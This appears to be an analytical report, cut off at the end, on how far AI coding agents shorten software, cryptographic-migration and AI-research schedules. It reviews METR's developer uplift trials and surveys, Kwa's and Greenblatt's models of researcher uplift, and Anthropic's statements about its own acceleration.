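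The view is weakest where a supposedly fixed stage is a wait for someone else's labour. One of Ivezic's own examples is a cloud team that can't list its cryptography for six months because it is busy with another migration. Coding agents could help with both jobs. A vendor's release date is outside the customer's control, but it depends partly on the vendor's engineering work, and the vendor can use coding agents too. An approval board that meets weekly will meet more than 150 times in three years, so the interval between meetings can't by itself explain a migration that lasts three to seven years. The number of changes that people can examine and supervise at once probably matters more, and AI might raise it.

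Too little labour may also have gone into public scrutiny. Live in the Future estimates that the two rounds of signature review took 4,400 researcher-hours, which over 30 months is slightly less than one person working full time. If that is roughly right, the review involved much less work than its length suggests. Forkast reports that Mythos Preview found a flaw in HAWK, one of the nine remaining candidates, in only 60 hours. Entrust's *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* (2026) treats the algorithm's withdrawal as proof that the public process works, which is fair, but the process had already passed HAWK twice.

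If AI had made the choosing stage of NIST's first selection five times faster, that stage would have taken 11 months instead of 55, and the whole process 48 months instead of 92. This would have shortened the schedule by a factor of 1.92 without changing the call for submissions or the drafting of standards. The estimate assumes that a concentrated search can replace the slow arrival of new ideas, and HAWK is only one case. Finding more attacks can also lengthen a schedule if designers have to repair an algorithm and reviewers have to start again.

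The estimate for the migration also falls considerably if some of the fixed work is reclassified. On Ivezic's proportions, two of the ten years are compressible and eight are fixed. If half of the fixed time is really spent waiting for other people's labour, and AI makes that part four times faster as well as the two compressible years, the migration takes 5.5 years, compared with 8.5 on Ivezic's proportions and four on Campbell's.

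Campbell offers a test of this argument, predicting that the time for change approvals, FIPS validation and government authorisations will stay about the same in programmes that use AI. If those times fall, both Campbell and Ivezic have underestimated how much AI could shorten schedules.

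## The case that the size of the speedup is unknown

Campbell and Ivezic disagree about how much of a schedule AI can speed up. How many times faster AI makes that part, the s in Amdahl's formula, is a separate question. In early 2026, METR concluded that its own trials could no longer measure this speedup. METR (2026) thought AI tools were probably speeding developers up more than they had a year earlier, but called its latest data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase.

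Someone who holds this view can still suspect that the true speedup is very large. Measuring it directly requires people to do some work without AI, and those who gain most from AI are probably the least willing to give it up. METR's later estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as before doesn't establish the size of the speedup, because it concerns a whole company's research rather than the time a developer needs for a task.

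The uncertainty about the speedup matters more when p, the share of the critical path that AI can accelerate, is larger. METR's figures for the tools of late 2025 and early 2026 range from a task speedup of about 1.04, in one group of a trial, to a median of 3 in a survey. If p is 20%, Amdahl's law gives a schedule compression between 1.01 and 1.15 over that range, so people who expect fixed stages to dominate can largely ignore the question. If p is 80%, the compression could be anywhere from 1.03 to 2.14, which is a wide enough range to change a plan.

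### Trials of older tools

In a randomised trial, researchers decide by chance who may use AI, or on which tasks, so any consistent difference in the results should come from AI. In a 2023 trial, Peng and colleagues asked developers to write a JavaScript HTTP server, a program that answers requests from web browsers. Those with GitHub Copilot, which then mainly suggested code as they typed, finished 55.8% faster, according to *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026).

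The figure is the time saved, so the task speedup was about 2.3. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) gives a confidence interval of 21% to 89% for the time saved. The estimate is therefore imprecise, since that interval corresponds to speedups from 1.3 to 9. The trial is also poor evidence about work on a large existing codebase, because everyone did the same self-contained exercise.

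Cui and colleagues tested Copilot in three field experiments with 4,867 developers doing their ordinary jobs at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. Developers with access to it completed 26% more tasks. This figure measures output, and it is an average across developers whose gains differed widely. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) describes the gain as concentrated among junior developers, with little or no measurable speedup for senior developers who knew their codebase. The few specialists who have maintained a cryptographic library for years would be more like those senior developers.

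The measured speedup depends on what is counted too. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* also cites a result by Cui and colleagues that pull requests per week rose by 12.9–21.8% at Microsoft but only 7.5–8.7% at Accenture.

METR's first trial ran from February to June 2025, with newer tools and harder work. Sixteen experienced open-source developers provided 246 real tasks from their own mature projects, and METR randomly allowed or barred AI on each one. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards the developers still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

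One of the sixteen, who writes as Domenic, has described how work can feel faster while taking longer. Domenic maintains jsdom, which imitates much of a web browser in JavaScript and has over a million lines of code. Between mid-March and 20 April 2025, Domenic spent about 31 hours of weekend time on 19 tasks, nine of them with AI. For those nine, Domenic mainly used the agent in the code editor Cursor, with models such as Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude Code had just come out as a preview, and Domenic gave up on it after a networking problem.

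The agents repeatedly broke the project's conventions, so Domenic had to check everything they wrote. They also tended to implement web standards from outdated memory instead of reading the text. One model produced a long argument for adding a constant that isn't in the standard. On the tasks without AI, Domenic just wrote code in a familiar codebase. But getting an agent to write dozens of similar tests was more fun than writing them by hand, which may be why it felt productive.

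No developer did the same task twice, so the trial can't show how much time AI saved or added on any one task. With AI, one batch of tests took Domenic 4 hours 20 minutes instead of the predicted hour. Without AI, a bug fix took six minutes instead of the predicted 20. A useful estimate requires averaging over many tasks and adjusting for how long the developers expected each to take.

The trial also required Domenic to work on one task at a time, a way of using AI that some developers were about to abandon. By the time of writing, Domenic would have preferred to write detailed instructions for all nine AI tasks, run them in parallel, and review one agent's code while the others worked.

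The confidence interval for the 19% slowdown runs from 2% to 39%. It accounts for the random choice of which tasks got AI, but not for how the result might change with other developers, projects or instructions. A single trial can't show how large that variation is, so *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* estimates it from collections of medical and economic trials. Under the widest of the resulting assumptions, the average effect of early-2025 AI could lie between 55% less time and 193% more. The probability that AI slowed developers down on average is 66–79%, depending on the assumptions.

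That width is a good reason not to treat 19% as a constant, even for the tools of early 2025. But most of it comes from the borrowed trials rather than METR's own data, so it isn't a finding about AI.

### METR's second trial

METR began another trial in August 2025, as agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex were spreading among open-source developers. Ten developers returned from the first trial and 47 joined from a wider range of projects, some of them smaller and newer. They had a median of ten years' experience. The data cover more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories (a repository holds a project's code and its history). As before, developers described each task before learning whether they could use AI on it.

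In this table, a negative change means tasks took less time with AI. The last column converts the change into a task speedup, where a figure below 1 means AI slowed the work down.

| Group | Change in task time | Confidence interval | Task speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 developers, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 (0.72 to 0.98) |
| 10 returning developers, late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 (0.92 to 1.61) |
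| 47 new developers, late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 (0.92 to 1.18) |

Both later intervals include zero, so neither group's result rules out a small slowdown. The signs are easy to misread, because METR wrote of "a speedup of -18%", which literally means a slowdown, and Domenic gives the first trial's interval with the opposite signs, as roughly −40% to −2%.

Other people got the direction of the effect right but overstated the evidence. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, objected to posts that presented the second trial as proof of an 18% productivity boost. The 18% is a reduction in time, it comes from ten people, and METR didn't consider the data reliable.

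METR distrusts the result mainly because of a selection effect, a bias that arises when the people or tasks in a study differ from those outside it. More developers than before declined to take part because they would have to do half of their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made refusing easier. The developers who declined were likely those who expected the most from AI.

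Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did take part told METR that they hadn't submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without, for fear of having to do them by hand.

A trial can miss a large speedup if developers withhold the tasks AI helps with most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Nine take two hours with or without AI, and the tenth takes 20 hours by hand but two with AI. AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 20, a speedup of 1.9. If the developer withholds the tenth task, the trial will show no speedup.

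The trial had other problems, which METR judged less severe:

- Some developers worked on something else while an agent was running, and then found it hard to report how long the original task had taken.
- Some produced different work with AI, for example with more tests or documentation, so the two times didn't always buy the same thing.
- Some were less likely to finish a task if they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If the abandoned tasks were the slow ones, the remaining figures make work without AI look faster than it was.

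METR concluded that its estimates were probably a lower bound on the true speedup. It added that the selection seemed to affect only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias. But a few tasks can account for most of the hours saved, as the tenth task does in the example.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) used the public data to estimate how large the bias might be. AI cut task time by 6% across the whole sample, by 12% where developers had predicted it would save at least an hour, and by 5% elsewhere. The largest estimated reduction for any one developer was 25%. TFD then assumed that half of the developers and tasks were missing and that the missing half resembled the upper end of those observed. This raised the overall reduction to about 20%, a task speedup of 1.25.

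TFD admits that no such adjustment can correct for tasks that nobody observed. The sample includes no task that AI made close to ten times faster.

The calculation also uses the logarithms of task times, so it averages the proportional change in each task and gives a 20-hour task no more weight than a two-hour one. Total hours matter more for a schedule. In the example, AI cut them by 47%, but this method would give a reduction of about 21% even if the developer had submitted all ten tasks.

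In under a year, the estimate moved from a slowdown for the original sixteen developers to a speedup for the ten who returned. The data can't show how much of that shift came from changes in the tools, the developers' months of practice, or the absence of the other six.

### Asking developers directly

Surveys avoid the problem of refusal because nobody has to give up AI to answer one. METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and published the results in May. The respondents included 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and PhD students. The median respondent reported doing tasks three times as fast with AI. When METR asked how much more *valuable* their work had become, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording.

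The speedup on a task can differ from the speedup on a whole project because people change what they do when some tasks take less time. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week. The speedup on that task is very large, but the researcher would never have spent a week on it, so the project may gain little. METR calls such work a "Cadillac task".

In METR's example of an engineer who writes documents and pull requests, a fivefold speedup on pull requests is a gain of 67% when measured on the work the engineer did in a day before the speedup, and 200% when measured on the work done in a day after it. METR also assumes that the value of the work equals the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of pull requests. Under that assumption, value rises by 124%. The engineer could truthfully report any of these three figures.

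The smallest of the three measures applies to the schedule of a project with a settled scope, so a reported speed of 3 may shorten that schedule by much less than a factor of 3. But METR's ranking of the measures assumes that people know where AI helps them and spend their time accordingly, and the first trial gives some reason to doubt this.

People also misjudge their own speed. Developers in the first trial overestimated AI's effect by about 40 percentage points. If the survey's respondents were wrong by the same amount, the threefold speedup they reported, a 67% cut in time, would be a 27% cut, or a speedup of about 1.4. Nobody knows whether the error is still that large. But respondents recalled that AI was already making their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR's first trial was recording a slowdown. Both results could be right, since the survey covered different people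 and asked about value, but the mismatch is a reason for caution about the factors of 2 that respondents reported for March 2026 and 2.5 that they expected for March 2027.

METR gives further reasons for caution. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded. Two of the value questions should have produced roughly the same answer but didn't. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

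METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. Because they knew about the first trial, they may have corrected their estimates or overcorrected them. They may also do work that AI helps less. METR leans weakly towards the view that they corrected their estimates.

One result does fit the larger estimates. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR treats this as weak evidence, partly because answers varied greatly and partly because employers get much of the benefit.

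Records of AI use, like surveys, have a selection effect. Tamkin and McCrory (2025) used conversations with Claude to estimate that it raises productivity across the economy by about 17%. They found that people regularly used Claude for about 11% of work tasks, weighted by wages, and estimated that it cut the time these tasks took by 80%. The 17% comes from putting these figures into a standard economic formula, 0.11 × ln 5.

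METR thinks this estimate is probably too high, because people bring Claude the tasks it does well. Claude may translate one paragraph five times faster than a translator, but that doesn't make all of the translator's work five times faster.

### Why the results are hard to combine

Researchers often pool small trials with conflicting results to get a better average. Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, reviewed the literature on coding assistants and judged pooling infeasible because the studies differ too much in what they measure, how they measure it and on which tasks. They counted 187 markers of productivity or related outcomes, such as commits, satisfaction and lines of code, while a typical study used five.

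Studies measure "task completion time" in different ways. Some researchers timed the work, while others asked for a rating on a scale, a percentage estimate or an account in an interview. Averaging measured times with ratings does not give a meaningful figure.

There is also less good evidence than the number of publications suggests. Wittig and colleagues screened 3,746 papers from 12 major software engineering venues and found five that met their criteria, though other searches added more. The findings they collected were often positive, but more often when researchers asked for opinions than when they measured something or tested it statistically. METR's first trial showed the same gap between felt and measured speed.

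Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues (2026) conjecture in *Vibe Coding* that much of the disagreement may arise because AI speeds up work on new code, but the gain shrinks or reverses on mature codebases. This would explain why developers who wrote a small server from scratch saved so much time while maintainers of old projects lost some. If they are right, a speedup measured on Jiayao Qi's Ethereum prototype, which was largely new code, wouldn't carry over to a post-quantum migration, which means changing old systems.

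No study in their review was designed to test the conjecture. METR's second trial is weak evidence against it, because the new recruits, some of whom worked on smaller and newer projects, gained less than the returning developers. However, the two groups' intervals overlap almost completely, and either group may have withheld the tasks that AI would have helped with most.

### Designs that could narrow the range

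METR has proposed six ways to continue. Each avoids some of the problems of the second trial, at a price.

| Design | What it would fix | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Short, intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay | More people would accept a spell without AI and submit all their tasks | A few days' work may not resemble a long project |
| Observation of ordinary work, through commits or records of agent sessions | Nobody would have to give up AI | People choose when to use AI, so there is no fair comparison |
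| Better questionnaires, combined with studies of how people spend their time | Researchers could ask about value as well as speed | People misjudge what they would have done without AI |
| Fixed tasks, the same for everyone | Participants couldn't withhold the tasks that suit AI | The chosen tasks may not be typical |
| Tests of agents working alone | Researchers wouldn't need to recruit people to work without AI | An agent's success isn't the same as a person's time saved |
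| Random assignment of whole developers, with AI for all their tasks or for none | Developers couldn't withhold a task for fear of losing AI on that one | More would refuse to take part, and small effects would be harder to detect |

Tests of agents are the easiest to repeat for each new model, but a high score can mislead. In March 2026 METR reported that maintainers would not merge about half of the changes by recent agents that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark. The score doesn't include the time people spend repairing or rejecting such changes.

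*We need to get serious about uplift studies* also proposes a fixed set of 50 tasks, each with an estimate of how long it would take a person without AI. For example, a basic JavaScript interpreter might be estimated at 80 hours. Engineers would then do the tasks with the latest agent, in about an hour each on average, at a cost of around $10,000 per new model.

This way, nobody has to spend the 80 hours, but the human time in the comparison is then a guess. If the interpreter would really have taken 40 hours, the measured speedup is twice the true one. The error would matter less for comparing successive models, as long as the tasks and estimates stayed the same. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 people who run such trials and includes standard task libraries among the emerging solutions it documents.

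METR has since tried a study design in which no one has to work without AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants all tried to make the same script run faster. The script fine-tunes a model (trains an existing model further). The pilot randomly assigned each participant to work with Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup.

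This design removes both of the main selection problems, since everyone had a capable model and nobody could choose the task. But the 1.8-fold speedup is relative to Opus 4.6, so the speedup over working without AI depends on how much Opus 4.6 already helped. If Opus 4.6 doubled people's speed on this task, Fable 5 would make them 3.6 times as fast as they would be unaided. If Opus 4.6 made them only 20% faster, the figure would be about 2.2.

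The task also favoured AI, because a script's running time gives a quick and unambiguous score. METR counted hours of active human work, so the comparison leaves out the time participants spent waiting for the agents or for the script to finish, which a project's schedule would include.

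## Does faster engineering speed up research? Evidence from AI laboratories

Much of the research at an AI laboratory is software engineering. To test an idea for a better training method, a researcher writes code, runs it on the company's computers and compares the new model's scores with the old model's. If coding agents speed up research anywhere, they should do so here. The laboratories keep records of how their staff use the agents, and in 2026 Anthropic let outside evaluators study some of these records.

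### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people. METR's staff interviewed around 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment. It saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but didn't try the models itself.

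Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimates that since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumption about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which is almost no acceleration, to 2.9, and most of these alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

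The figure also depends on which models are included, and it drops to 1.4 with models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that adding the latest unreleased models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Adding them also made it harder to explain the rise as a single jump when Claude Mythos Preview arrived.

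METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models doesn't explain the change, but thinks that factors other than AI probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagree about AI's share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to implement and now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

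Outsiders can examine the rise in the index for themselves, but they can't check the 80% and have to rely largely on METR's word for what caused the rise. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The missing parts include METR's reasons for giving AI most of the credit, as Cotra notes, and its analysis of possible bottlenecks. Publishing the redacted evidence might not have settled the question, since much of it, according to METR, had several plausible interpretations.

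### Why a faster index is not a shorter project

If the index rises twice as fast, a gain that used to take a year takes six months. There are several reasons not to read this as a schedule compression of 2.

Scores on an index of AI capabilities can start rising faster even if researchers aren't working faster. Epoch AI, the research group behind the original index, examined four measures of AI capabilities in an earlier study and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. The cause appeared to be one good idea, reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

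Nobody knows whether ten index points near the top of the scale take as much research as ten near the bottom. This is partly why METR's estimate changes so much with its assumptions about difficulty.

The most important difference between AI research and cryptographic engineering is the goal. A laboratory that wants higher scores can drop an idea that isn't working and try another, but the engineers of a cryptographic protocol have to finish that protocol, including the parts that turn out to be hard. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that laboratories publish how much of their AI research AI performs, how well people oversee the agents, and how the company divides its computing power. None of these measurements would show how long a project takes.

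### From lines of code to research

The index measures the end of the process, while Anthropic's figures on code measure the beginning. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that the company's engineers were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that Claude had written more than 80% of what they merged in May. Output per engineer had been flat from 2021 to 2024. Anthropic adds that the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures the number of lines, not their quality.

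Kwa (2026), a note by METR's Thomas Kwa, works out what eight times as much code implies for research. The conclusions are Kwa's own, and others at METR disagree. Kwa wants to find *researcher uplift*, which is how many times faster researchers would have to work without AI to match what they do with it.

Kwa starts from a standard economic formula, the Cobb-Douglas production function:

Y = C^*a* × R^(1 − *a*)

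Y is the value of the research, C is the amount of code, R is the amount of everything else (thinking, writing, running experiments, talking to colleagues), and *a* is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. The sign ^ means "to the power of". Multiplying C by M while R stays the same multiplies Y by M^*a*. With M = 8 and *a* = 0.5, researcher uplift is the square root of 8, or 2.83. METR used the same formula for its engineer who writes documents and pull requests.

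The formula fixes how easily code can stand in for other work. If the two are complements, like left and right shoes, more code is of little use without more of everything else. If they are substitutes, like butter and margarine, extra code can replace other work. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is low for complements and high for substitutes. Kwa's more general formula is

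U = (*a* × g^(σ − 1) + 1 − *a*)^(1/(σ − 1))

where U is researcher uplift and g is how many times faster an hour of coding has become. At σ = 0 this turns into Amdahl's law. At σ = 2 it has the same form as Gustafson's formula, and as σ approaches 1 it becomes Cobb-Douglas. So the old argument between Amdahl and Gustafson reappears here as a question about a single number.

The estimated uplift does not depend heavily on σ, because Anthropic reported how much code people produced, which already reflects how they chose to spend their time. σ would matter much more if we knew only how much faster coding had become. An eightfold speedup per hour gives an uplift of 2.2 at σ = 0.5 and 4.5 at σ = 2.

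| How code relates to other work | Speedup per hour of coding needed to explain 8× the code | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complements (σ = 0.5) | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| In between (σ = 1) | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| Substitutes (σ = 2) | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

If code and other work are complements, researchers spend the time they save on other work. To write eight times as much code in a third of the old coding time, they would have to be 23 times as productive per hour, but the extra code would have limited value. If the two are substitutes, researchers spend most of the day coding, so a much smaller speedup explains the same output, and the extra code is worth more. These differences in speedup and value nearly cancel. Kwa notes that this is partly luck, since they cancel best when M is close to 7.4.

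The same reasoning rules out a strict bottleneck. Suppose coding took half of researchers' time and every unit of research needed code and other work in fixed proportions. Even instant coding could then only double the amount of code, because researchers would spend all their time on the other work. Anthropic's staff produced eight times as much code. But the bottleneck is ruled out only for a laboratory where researchers can always think of more things to try. In a single project with a settled scope, the proportions are much closer to fixed. If coding is half the work in such a project and becomes eight times faster, Amdahl's law implies that the whole project becomes 1.78 times faster.

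Kwa's result is much more sensitive to *a*. Kwa chose 0.5 because it was roughly the median of what colleagues found reasonable. The uplift would be 1.87 if researchers had spent 30% of their time coding, and 4.29 if they had spent 70%.

### Is eight times the code eight times the work?

AI may write more lines of code to do the same thing. In METR's early-2025 trial, the ten developers who completed tasks both with and without AI added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when AI was allowed, with a central estimate of 1.83 that Kwa calls "sketchy". Dividing the eightfold increase in code by 1.83 leaves 4.37 times as much code, which gives an uplift of 2.09. At this lower figure, the uplift depends more on how code and other work combine. It is 2.22 if they are complements and 1.97 if they are substitutes.

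Kwa doubts that verbose code inflates the figure by much more than a factor of two. Code per person was 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025, when AI already wrote most of it. It rose to 5.8 and then 8.0 times the old level within six months, though the newer models didn't seem much more verbose than the older ones. But Kwa concedes that researchers who no longer have time to read the code may let it grow longer than necessary.

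AI probably also speeds up important code the least, so Kwa built a second version of the model in which important code gets a much smaller speedup than unimportant code. In one plausible case, AI makes unimportant code 22.6 times faster to write and important code 2.8 times faster. Across the cases Kwa finds believable, the uplift is 2.33 to 2.66, or 1.84 to 2.08 after the correction for wordiness.

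Much of the new code may have little value. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks, and a rewrite of a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check. In a more impressive case described by Anthropic, Claude made over 800 fixes in April 2026 that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. But Anthropic lists this work among the things that "simply wouldn't have happened otherwise". If nobody would have spent four years on the fixes, they were worth less to the company than four years of an engineer's time.

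Kwa replies first that the model already assumes each extra piece of code is worth less than the one before. His second reply is that most people at METR get less than a 25-fold speedup on such work, so if they still choose to do it, each hour's worth, measured by the time it would have taken by hand, must be worth at least 1/25 as much as an hour's worth of the core code they would otherwise write. This second reply sets a very low minimum and assumes that people use their time well, which is also disputed.

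Researchers may spend too much time writing code with agents because it can be fun. Kwa attributes the misjudgements in METR's first trial partly to inexperience with AI. Anthropic's staff are experienced with AI, but Kwa accepts that they may still spend too long coding and that the problem probably grows as the tools improve.

Nate Rush, who commented on a draft, agreed that an uplift of 2 was plausible but thought a single metric shouldn't change anyone's mind so much. Rush estimates that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, staff produce closer to 2.5 times as much real code. The uplift would then be about 1.6. Rush also worried about who is included in the average, since Anthropic counts anyone who contributed code in the past twelve months.

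Kwa doubts that changes in this group distort the figure much, and replies that the uplift could be below 2 only if wordiness, low-value code or badly spent time had very large effects and AI helped little outside coding. Even a 1.3-fold speedup of work outside coding would raise the original 2.83 to 3.22. Kwa's final estimate is an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone. Rush's numbers don't look extreme, though, and only Anthropic has the data to settle the disagreement.

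### Why computing power lowers the effect

A researcher who writes the code for an experiment in an hour instead of a day still has to run it. AI companies have a limited number of chips, so faster researchers soon compete for them.

Kwa takes an estimate of this effect from Ryan Greenblatt, who guesses in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that the speed of AI research is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Labour here means researcher uplift, and compute the computing power for experiments. With compute unchanged, an uplift of 2.83 makes research 2.83^0.55 = 1.77 times as fast.

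Unlike Kwa, Greenblatt also calculates the effect of faster research on overall AI progress. About two thirds of that progress comes from better methods, and the rest comes from training larger models on more chips, which faster research doesn't change. Overall progress is therefore ⅔ × 1.77 + ⅓, or about 1.51, times as fast.

| | Kwa's starting point | Corrected for wordiness | Rush's numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
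| Growth in useful code per person | 8.0 | 4.4 | 2.5 |
| Researcher uplift | 2.83 | 2.09 | 1.58 |
| Speed of research | 1.77 | 1.50 | 1.29 |
| Speed of AI progress overall | 1.51 | 1.33 | 1.19 |

Greenblatt is unsure of the exponents and thinks a labour exponent of 0.3 or 0.7 is somewhat plausible. With an uplift of 2.83, research would be 1.37 times as fast at 0.3 and 2.07 times as fast at 0.7.

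These figures are lower than METR's. On Greenblatt's numbers, the 1.7-fold acceleration that the AI Futures Project attributes to AI alone requires a researcher uplift of about 3.7. Cotra estimates that doubling progress requires more, between 4 and 9. Her model gives labour and experiments equal weight, so labour has to rise by the square of the acceleration in research. She then raises the figure to perhaps 10, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner and each new one takes more work.

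Part of the gap may be due to timing, since the code figures cover April to June and METR's estimate covers October, when staff had stronger models. AI may also have sped up work other than coding, which Kwa's calculation deliberately leaves out. Or AI may have contributed less to the acceleration than METR guesses. Cotra cites informal Slack polls to support a figure near 10. In those polls, Anthropic's staff put their own speedup at about 12 on average. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

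### What Anthropic said about its own speedup

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it wrote that AI's contribution was "well short of" a sustained doubling of the company's overall pace, and that AI was helping more with engineering than with research judgement. Yet in a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent had reported producing about four times as much with the model as without AI.

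Kwa points out that these statements can both be true, because one concerns people and the other concerns the whole company's progress. But on Greenblatt's numbers, a fourfold uplift would speed up progress by a factor of 1.75, which is close to 2. Greenblatt thought the staff's estimate was wrong and put researcher uplift at only about 1.55. Anthropic had also claimed that doubling the speed of progress would require roughly ten times the uplift it observed. If the observed uplift was 4, the required uplift would be about 40, compared with about 5.3 under Greenblatt's model.

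METR (2026) had already criticized Anthropic's February risk report in May, finding that it didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR's objections included the survey's small sample and its framing.

Anthropic's public risk report of August described a significant speedup from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low, but still found a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early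 warning threshold.

That threshold is met if the rate of progress has doubled, or is expected to double, from the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on anything it had observed in current ones.

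The wording changed a lot between April and November, but the estimates behind it changed less from August on. A figure just below 2 fits the August description, "not yet a factor of 2", and can also meet the November threshold, because that threshold counts expected progress. Anyone who dated the acceleration from these announcements would probably place it too late.

### Fields without automatic scoring

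Much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) considers the central finding significant but doubts how well it applies to more complex work. Anthropic's tests show how much the results depend on scoring.

AI does best when a computer can score every attempt. Anthropic regularly gives its models code that trains a small AI model and asks them to make it run faster. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast, and by April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

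Agents can also do well on an open research problem if someone first builds a way to score results. Anthropic had a team of them study how a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In a week, two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

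The results are weaker for judgement. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, and had its models suggest a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time. However, Anthropic had picked those moments because the researcher chose badly. At 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time.

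METR has begun to test such work directly. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes more open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new tests of AI. METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

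Checking can slow down even a laboratory that can score much of its work automatically. Anthropic reports that human code review became a bottleneck once its staff began merging much more code, and cites Amdahl's law as the reason. Claude now also reviews every proposed change. The company found that this review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website.

Other fields also differ in how much of their research is coding. If researchers in a field spend a fifth of their time on code, producing eight times as much code gives an uplift of 8^0.2, or 1.52, and only 1.34 after the correction for wordiness. Such a field may have an advantage over AI research, since people who need few large experiments don't have to wait for chips. But a severalfold gain would have to come mostly from AI's help with the other four fifths of the work, such as finding ideas and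 checking arguments.

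## Cryptographic research: finding results and checking them

On 28 July 2026 Anthropic published two attacks on cryptographic algorithms that Claude Mythos Preview had found in about a week each. People could check the first, on a candidate for a post-quantum signature standard called HAWK, by running a program. Nobody could run the second, which was on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. The two cases show how much of the time AI saves in finding a result is then spent checking it.

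### The HAWK attack

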